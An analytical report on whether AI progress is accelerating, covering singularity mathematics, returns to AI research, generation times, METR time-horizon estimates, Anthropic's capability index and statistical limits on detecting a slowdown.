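The dates are outdated because they start from the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, and horizons have since grown faster. The more basic problem is that the model treats compute as the only limit on research, which leaves no room for AI to speed up its own development. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly thanks to AI and, according to Globaia's summary, without faster growth in training compute. This is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality.

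### Feedback and faster-than-exponential growth

If AI helps to build better AI, the growth rate depends on the level already reached. The equation x′ = k·x^r, which gives a falling growth rate when r is below 1, can describe this feedback when r is above 1. Each doubling then takes 1/2^(r−1) as long as the one before. With r = 2, each takes half as long, so if the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The rule in *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes 10% less time, corresponds to an r of about 1.15.

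For this equation, any r above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. Ord set out to find whether that is true of faster-than-exponential growth in general or only of this formula. He replaced k·x^r with an arbitrary positive function f(x) and added up the time needed for each small gain. The time to go from x₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

and there is a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For growth to be super-exponential, f only has to grow faster than x itself, so that the relative growth rate rises without limit. Some functions meet the second condition without meeting the first.

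Ord's main example is x′ = x·log x. Its relative growth rate is log x, which rises by the same amount with every doubling. With natural logarithms and time in years, x takes 0.69 years to go from 2 to 4, then 0.41 years to reach 8 and 0.29 to reach 16. After about seven years it reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. But x never becomes infinite, because the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit.

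Ord gives one way this equation could arise. More AI researchers do more total work, and each might also become slightly more productive by drawing on the others' results. If individual productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, total output follows x·log x. But only a narrow range of functions gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Raising the logarithm to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity, while duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could slow growth to exponential or slower.

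A formula with a singularity could fit well over a huge range of capability and then fail as some limit comes into play, so someone can use one without expecting infinite intelligence. Ord compares this to an exponential that turns out to be the start of an S-curve.

### Diminishing returns to research

Feedback has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imagined group of AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers' worth of ideas, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

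If the second doubling needs 6 papers and the third 18, they take 3 months and 4.5 months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes longer and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers and the third 4.5, they take 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. The formula then reaches infinity after 8 months, because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to that total. Growth is exactly exponential only if the work doubles each time.

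Forethought summarises this in one number, the return to research (ρ), which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each software doubling takes 2^(1/ρ − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if ρ is above 1 and slows if it is below. In the feedback equation, r = 2 − 1/ρ. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's work on how fast software improved as research effort grew, and the last column shows the change in doubling time that each would imply.

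| Field | Estimated ρ | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, and a preliminary analysis suggested that ρ for language models was at least as high. But the 5th to 95th percentile range for vision ran from 0.8, where each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, to 2.4, where each takes a third less time. The vision analysis also measured effort by the number of researchers, whose average quality may have changed. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the ratio λ/β plays the same role as ρ, and the estimate they cite for OpenAI is about 0.95. The available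 estimates therefore lie on both sides of 1, the value at which doubling times stay constant.

Progress can still be fast at first when ρ is below 1. Forethought works through a case where ρ is 0.7 and automation has cut the doubling time of AI software to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

These calculations assume that extra AI researchers are as useful as extra research effort was in the past. But on fixed hardware, they would have to share the same compute for experiments. In the labour variant of Whitfill and colleagues' model, labour has about two thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute has one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises the effective research input by only about 59%, and growth accelerates only if two thirds of ρ is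 more than 1. The vision estimate of 1.4 would become about 0.94, which is just below 1, so growth would slow.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to such an explosion but finds the objection unconvincing. In a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them. Because the estimates are so close to 1, a modest error in any of them could change a forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth.

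### Generation time and its floor

Even if returns to research are high enough, AI can't improve itself continuously, because developers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics.

It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each trip achieves:

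doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per generation

Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and keeps halving. This growth never reaches a singularity, because only two generations fit into a year and each multiplies capability by a finite amount. The doubling time halves once per generation, not once per doubling, and each generation contains twice as many doublings as the last, so every generation still takes six months.

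In a model with separate generations, Ord proves that a singularity requires both that capability would grow beyond every limit if the loop ran forever and that generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. If generation times shrink fast enough, even adding a fixed amount of capability each generation is sufficient.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described how growth could speed up. Suppose AI systems that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and the whole infinite series four years. In practice, someone still has to build the faster chips, and manufacturing doesn't speed up just because the chip designers think faster.

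Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system could rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains from improving them alone would probably run out quickly. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing the next technology for making chips can take decades. Training runs are an important step, and they are getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, when a singularity would require them to get shorter. AI could still shorten the work between runs, though.

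A minimum generation time turns accelerating growth back into exponential growth. Suppose each generation improves a system by 50%. The first takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time, but none can take less than a month. Without that minimum, the formula would reach infinity after 60 months. With it, the generation time falls to about a month after 11 generations and stays there. By month 60, the system is about 650 times better than at the start and improves by 50% a month, which is still extremely fast, but the growth rate has stopped rising. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would eventually become linear.

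Ord thinks the exponential version is quite plausible and sketches how it might unfold. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually capability levels off near a ceiling. A forecaster could measure shrinking doubling times during the super-exponential phase, extrapolate them correctly, and still wrongly predict a singularity.

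Measurements from a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because both of Ord's conditions depend on what happens at levels nobody has reached. But generation times do show how much room for acceleration is left. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

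## Has measured AI progress been slowing?

By most measures, AI progress has been speeding up. METR has published three main estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, each shorter than the one before.

| METR's estimate | Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | About 230 | 2023 onward | 4 months | 3 | 8 |
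| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | Public models, to late 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 |

### The time-horizon record

For the March 2025 estimate, Kwa and colleagues combined two existing sets of longer tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 short ones of their own. They said the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this faster figure came from only six data points.

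In January, METR (2026) added longer tasks, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

The new tasks explain only a small part of the drop from seven months to four. METR didn't re-estimate any models from before 2023, so the four-month figure leaves out the slower early years. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, or 6.4 months, which is close to the original estimate. Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of period, which suggests that growth sped up. Greenblatt's yearly figures also show faster growth, with a doubling time of about 185 days (2 doublings a year) in 2024 and 135 days (2.7 doublings a year) in 2025. Some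 of the change in 2024 may be an artefact of the test tasks, as Lewis argued.

Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of the year was already looking too low. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 because the recent trend was faster. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that increase would have taken almost nine months. But the estimate was very uncertain, and Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found the model slightly above the trend at 50% success but about on it at 80%.

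By May, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks long enough to test such models. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is only 10% shorter than the January figure. That isn't firm evidence of further acceleration, because the tasks had changed and ErnestScribbler found that different ways of handling the human times could shift the doubling time by almost as much.

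*METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing budgets that went to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. While that share was small, they could multiply it without spending much more overall. Once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The argument is sound, but METR's November figure does not show the slowdown yet.

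### Anthropic's capability index

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found a larger speed-up. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, the index combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a break and another to those after it, then comparing the slopes.

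A steeper slope on an index corresponds to a shorter doubling time for the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles with every k points on the index, and the index rises by s points a year. Then

doublings per year = s/k

doubling time = 12k/s months

If s becomes 1.9 times as large, so does the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time falls to 1/1.9, or 53%, of its old value. This relative change doesn't depend on k, the number of points per doubling. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to 67% and 36% of the old doubling time.

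To get a doubling time in months, we need both s and k. Anthropic put the slope at about 13.6 points a year for its leading models up to Opus 4.6. At roughly five points per doubling, as on the public index, that is 2.7 doublings a year, or one every 4.4 months. A slope 1.9 times as steep would give 5.2 doublings a year, or one every 2.3 months. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

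Two straight lines on an index correspond to two exponentials on the horizon scale, one slower and one faster. Because the fit describes only one change of pace, it can't show whether doubling times are still getting shorter. METR thinks the speed-up might be increasing, but the ratio of 1.9 doesn't establish that.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. Three of those models were more capable than any Anthropic had released, which helps explain why METR's ratio was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported for a recent public model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

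METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave the answers with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

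Readers outside Anthropic can't check much of this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the full post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster.

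METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. In that version, Anthropic had written that progress was faster "by less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data.

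### Was it a step, a catch-up or a faster trend?

The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs often bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted across such a jump gets steeper even if progress is equally fast before and after it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4.

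Some of Anthropic's public results fit Ord's reading. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored lower than Mythos Preview and was within the error bars of the old line. But the later, unreleased models kept scoring well above that line. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Even at 1.4 times the old pace, the doubling time would be almost 30% shorter.

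METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version found that progress had sped up by a factor of about two. These checks support the arithmetic, but they can't rule out problems that affect every version. Infobae lists two that METR itself raised. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration.

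Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its own rate of progress could have doubled while the best models in the world improved only a little faster than before.

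Combined revenue can grow faster even if no company speeds up, because the fastest-growing companies make up an increasing share of the total. In Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Todd describes OpenAI as growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic as growing 10-fold, with Anthropic's share of the total increasing.

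### Could rising inputs explain it?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam summarises their analysis in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and the AI agents its researchers use. If spending on all of these grows faster, models can improve faster even if each dollar achieves no more than before.

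Spending on AI agents makes the two explanations hard to separate. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. An economist could correctly count this use as a fast-growing input, and METR could correctly count the resulting progress as AI speeding up research.

If the acceleration came from companies increasing their budgets faster, it will fade once budgets return to their earlier growth rate. If each new model makes the next one easier to build, progress could keep accelerating without faster budget growth. METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

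### How often agents succeed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete work that its researchers give them. This is ordinary research work, which is often messier than METR's tasks. The paper groups tasks by how long a person would need and gives success rates for March and October. METR's logistic formula can turn those rates into rough time horizons.

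| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Rough horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Rough horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. It converts each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which the formula assumes fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. In March, the log-odds were −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones, so they fell by 0.69 per doubling of length. A line through these two points reaches zero, meaning 50% success, at 51 minutes. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, and the line reaches zero at 2 hours 13 minutes.

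The two horizons grew at different speeds because the log-odds improved more on the longer tasks. The October line is flatter, so it rises more slowly towards 80% as tasks get shorter. But both success rates are below 50%, so the 80% horizon is a long extrapolation. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes. At 36%, it would be 13 minutes, the same as in March. The 50% horizon would barely change in either case.

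The work that researchers delegated was changing too. Success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so a shift from coding to monitoring would alone raise the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

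OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that researchers were using agents much more for monitoring, but also delegating longer and higher-level work, which would pull success rates down. It's hard to say which change affected success rates more. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had needed a person to step in at least once.

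### Naam's case that real work is falling behind

Ramez Naam's case against the famous charts is based on these reports and similar figures from Google. He puts the 80% success horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Benchmarks give much longer horizons. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success to be 4 hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Naam also considered forecasts that convert newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons. These forecasts were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too high, and six hours for Google, which was 41 times too high.

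METR had warned people to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR's task times also come from people new to a project, while an expert might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates are for such an expert, that alone could reduce a nine-hour benchmark horizon to less than one hour of real work, though this would still be more than three times Naam's figure.

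Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more here. It rests on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, and the rough horizons above also support it. Over the seven months from March, METR's 3.6-month doubling time would give 3.8-fold growth, compared with 2.6-fold for OpenAI's 50% horizon and 1.3-fold for its 80% horizon.

The comparison at 80% supports Naam much more strongly but is less reliable. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a growth rate. Naam has a strong case that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unaided in real research. The evidence that AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly is weaker, because it covers only a few months at one company.

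### Slower fields and a three-year plateau

Progress is slower when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. In a June 2026 study, time horizons under this restriction doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the field. That is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings a year, compared with 3.3 in METR's latest estimate. Over three years, time horizons would grow 7-fold to 22-fold at these rates, and about 1,000-fold at METR's.

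These doubling times are long, but that doesn't mean they are getting longer. The contrast suggests that much of the recent progress came from training models to reason in writing, which the restriction prevents.

Models also lag behind on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results describe the level AI has reached, so neither can show whether progress is slowing.

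Benchmarks can miss important changes in AI, for example in mathematics. Rodriguez notes that AI's progress on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. Scores on exam-style tests may already be too close to the maximum to reflect that kind of advance.

OpenAI has also released perplexity scores for models that have finished their initial training on large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They had improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

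Over the period this chart covers, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in Lee's figures, or more than six doublings. Yet someone who relied on the chart in 2025 could easily have concluded that AI had reached a plateau. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through the later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. It also used only a small amount of text to measure perplexity, and Ord suspects that the plateau is partly an artefact.

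### Does any of this fit a "slowing exponential"?

Training compute, an input to AI progress, shows the clearest slowdown so far. Its growth slowed around 2018 and then settled at a lower rate. No capability measure described here shows the same pattern. Growth in the time horizon on well-defined software tasks has sped up since 2019. Growth in Anthropic's index has also sped up since October 2025, although the size of the index's speed-up is disputed.

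The best candidate for a slowdown in capability is the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success. Its recent growth looks slow, but it has slowed only if it was faster before. OpenAI's published record begins in January 2026, and the company changed its method between the September and November reports, so the figures so far could just as well reflect growth that has been slow all along.

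## How much data does it take to detect a slowdown?

OpenAI's figures cover too few months to show a slowdown. METR's record goes back to 2019, but it contains only a few leading models a year. With so little data, a forecaster can easily find a ceiling that isn't there or fail to notice that the growth rate has halved.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential. Write E for the exponential it follows at first, extended to the present, x for the curve's actual size and K for its ceiling. Then

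1/x = 1/E + 1/K

so any estimate of the ceiling depends on the gap between x and E. Suppose the latest time horizon is 2 hours.

| Early exponential, extended to today | Shortfall | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 20% | 10 hours |
| 2.2 hours | 9% | 22 hours |
| 2.1 hours | 5% | 42 hours |
| 2.02 hours | 1% | 202 hours |
| 2 hours | None | No ceiling |

According to METR, the choice of test tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. A much smaller change in the data can move the fitted curve's ceiling from 10 hours to infinity. The curve falls a factor of 2 below the exponential only once it is halfway to its ceiling.

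METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its chart. With only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", and METR has seen no evidence of growth slowing. The lack of such evidence makes a nearby ceiling less likely, but it can't rule out one a few times higher than the latest time horizon.

### The sigmoid fitted to METR's models

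*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that a plateau fits METR's data about as well as continued exponential growth. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR's original study had placed the inflection point of such a curve far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

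They compared this sigmoid with METR's exponential and with three versions of a model that separates a system's basic ability from its ability to reason step by step. Their table gives the mean squared error of each. The last column here gives the square root of that error, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
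| Two components, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The paper doesn't state the unit, but the numbers make sense only as square minutes. In square hours, even the best curve would typically miss by 5 hours, which is longer than any horizon in the data.

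Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, so the sigmoid's error can look small even if the curve fits older models poorly. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4 adds 16 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10% adds 188. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, where missing GPT-4 by a factor of 2 counts about 50 times as much as missing GPT-5 by 10%.

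A sigmoid can therefore have a small error in minutes while being badly wrong about older models. One such curve has its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of three and a half hours, and passes through the 40 minutes that METR measured for o1 in December 2024. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, a twelfth of the measured value, but the squared error is only 13 square minutes.

Logarithms suit this data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. A factor-of-2 uncertainty means a few minutes for GPT-4 but hours for a recent model.

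The table also compares curves that were fitted to different objectives. The version with two exponentials includes METR's single exponential as a special case, with the reasoning part set to zero. If both had been fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, the version with two exponentials could not have had the larger error, yet its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the curves by different methods, some curves have more adjustable numbers, and they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

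### What the fit implied about 2026

The paper doesn't give the sigmoid's ceiling, but we can estimate it from the inflection date, because a logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for o3 (released in April 2025) as 1 hour 32 minutes, Grok 4 (released in July) as 1 hour 50 minutes, and GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that runs close to these points is at about 1 hour 45 minutes at the inflection date in early June, so its ceiling is about three and a half hours.

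METR had already published a longer horizon than that in December 2025, when it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That estimate alone didn't refute the ceiling, because its confidence interval started below two hours. But METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. That model's confidence interval starts at about 5 hours, well above the ceiling. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the limit of what METR could measure.

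The forecast from the version with two sigmoids held up a little longer. It put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026, and it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. At METR's original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to a little under 7 hours by then. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had both passed that level by May, so growth had been faster than both the exponential and the plateau forecasts.

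Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that the data up to 2025 couldn't exclude a plateau, but the plateau they fitted turned out to be wrong within weeks.

### A product of S-curves

The paper's theorem is more useful than its fitted curve, because it describes exactly how an exponential could slow down in steps. Suppose total capability is the product of k technologies, each following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their inflection points are evenly spaced, α units of time apart:

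f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and α is at least 2. The relative growth rate of each factor is 1 minus its current size, so it is close to 1 while the technology is young and close to 0 once it has matured. In a product the growth rates add, which gives

g = k − (sum of the k factors)

The growth rate therefore starts at k and falls by 1 each time a technology matures, until it reaches zero. With four technologies and inflection points 6 units apart, the growth rate is about 4 at first, then 3 at time 9, 2 at time 15, 1 at time 21, and almost 0 at time 27.

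Ge and colleagues prove bounds for each phase. Before time 0, f stays within a factor of 5 of a pure exponential with rate k. After the last inflection point, it lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it roughly follows

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

whose growth rate, k − x/α, falls in a straight line. This is the rising half of the bell curve that results from extending a linear fall in the growth rate, but here growth stops at the peak instead of turning negative.

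The paper describes progress in the middle phase as continuing exponentially but with a shrinking base, which means the growth rate falls throughout that phase. If the technologies are widely spaced, someone who measured progress only between two drops in the growth rate would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no sign of the next drop.

The theorem also assumes that every technology contributes its full growth rate from the start, even those that mature much later. In reality, training models to reason contributed nothing before anyone did it. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more realistic. It multiplies basic ability by 1 plus a reasoning term, so reasoning has almost no effect while that term is small, then speeds growth up, and eventually matures. Growth can therefore accelerate before it slows, which the theorem doesn't allow. Whether it slows for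 good depends on whether another breakthrough of similar size arrives, and Ge and colleagues say this can be judged only from knowledge of the field.

### How large a slowdown could go unnoticed?

A simple calculation shows how much a growth rate can fall before the data reveal it. Take the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and fit

log₂ x = a + bt + ct²

where t is in years. The growth rate is b + 2ct doublings a year, so a negative c means that growth is slowing. If it falls steadily from 3 doublings a year to 1.5 over three years, 2c × 3 = −1.5 and c is −0.25.

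Suppose there are n models, evenly spaced over T years, and that they scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of σ doublings. (Here σ measures scatter and has nothing to do with the logistic function.) The standard error of c is then about

13.4σ / (√n · T²)

The 13.4 is √180, because the variance of t² over evenly spread times is T⁴/180.

The list used by Ge and colleagues has 12 models from March 2023 to November 2025. With a similar dataset of 15 models over three years and a scatter of 0.7 doublings (a factor of about 1.6), the standard error is 0.27, which is larger than the slowdown of 0.25. An estimate usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as evidence, so a forecaster would most likely miss a growth rate that had fallen by half.

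The next table shows how more data would help. In every row, growth slows steadily from 3 doublings a year to 1.5 over the whole period.

| Models | Years | Scatter, in doublings | Standard error of c | Chance of detecting the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 15% |
| 60 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 46% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 46% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 75% |

Having an 80% chance of detecting the slowdown within three years would require about 137 models. At five models a year, with growth slowing at the same pace, reaching an 80% chance would take about 4.7 years. By then growth would have slowed to 0.67 doublings a year.

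The slowdown is hard to see because a straight line fits it well. The best line is never more than 0.375 doublings, or about 30%, from the slowing curve, while a typical model's horizon is 0.7 doublings off the trend. Even if every horizon were measured perfectly, the line would explain 99.3% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR's original exponential had an R² of 0.98. An R² that high shows that horizons have grown enormously, but it is no evidence that the growth rate was constant.

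A sudden drop is somewhat easier to detect. Suppose growth fell from 3 to 1.5 doublings a year halfway through the three years. A forecaster who knew the date of the drop in advance and had data on 15 models would have a little over a 40% chance of detecting it.

It also helps to have a forecast from before the slowdown. If a quantity's growth slows steadily from 3 doublings a year to 1.5 over three years, it ends up 2.25 doublings below the old trend. If a forecaster had estimated that trend from 15 models over the previous three years, the forecast would be uncertain by about one doubling. The shortfall would then be more than twice that uncertainty, before allowing for scatter in the new measurements.

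Because T is squared, a slowdown is especially hard to detect in a short record. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026, a period about a ninth as long as three years. With the same number of points, those figures would need 81 times less scatter than a three-year record to show the same yearly fall in the growth rate.

### Measurement errors that look like a change of pace

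More measurements help only if their errors are unrelated to time, and many errors in AI tests affect the newest models most.

When an ordinary test runs out of hard questions, scores level off even if models are still improving. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect model couldn't legitimately score much above 93%.

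METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so when a model solves some of the hardest ones, few remain to show how much further it could go. The confidence interval on its horizon then becomes very wide, though the horizon itself doesn't settle at a maximum. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier and had a horizon of about 6 hours. The interval was therefore consistent with anything from no progress to about three and a half doublings in two months.

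METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, which is more than five months of progress at one doubling every four months.

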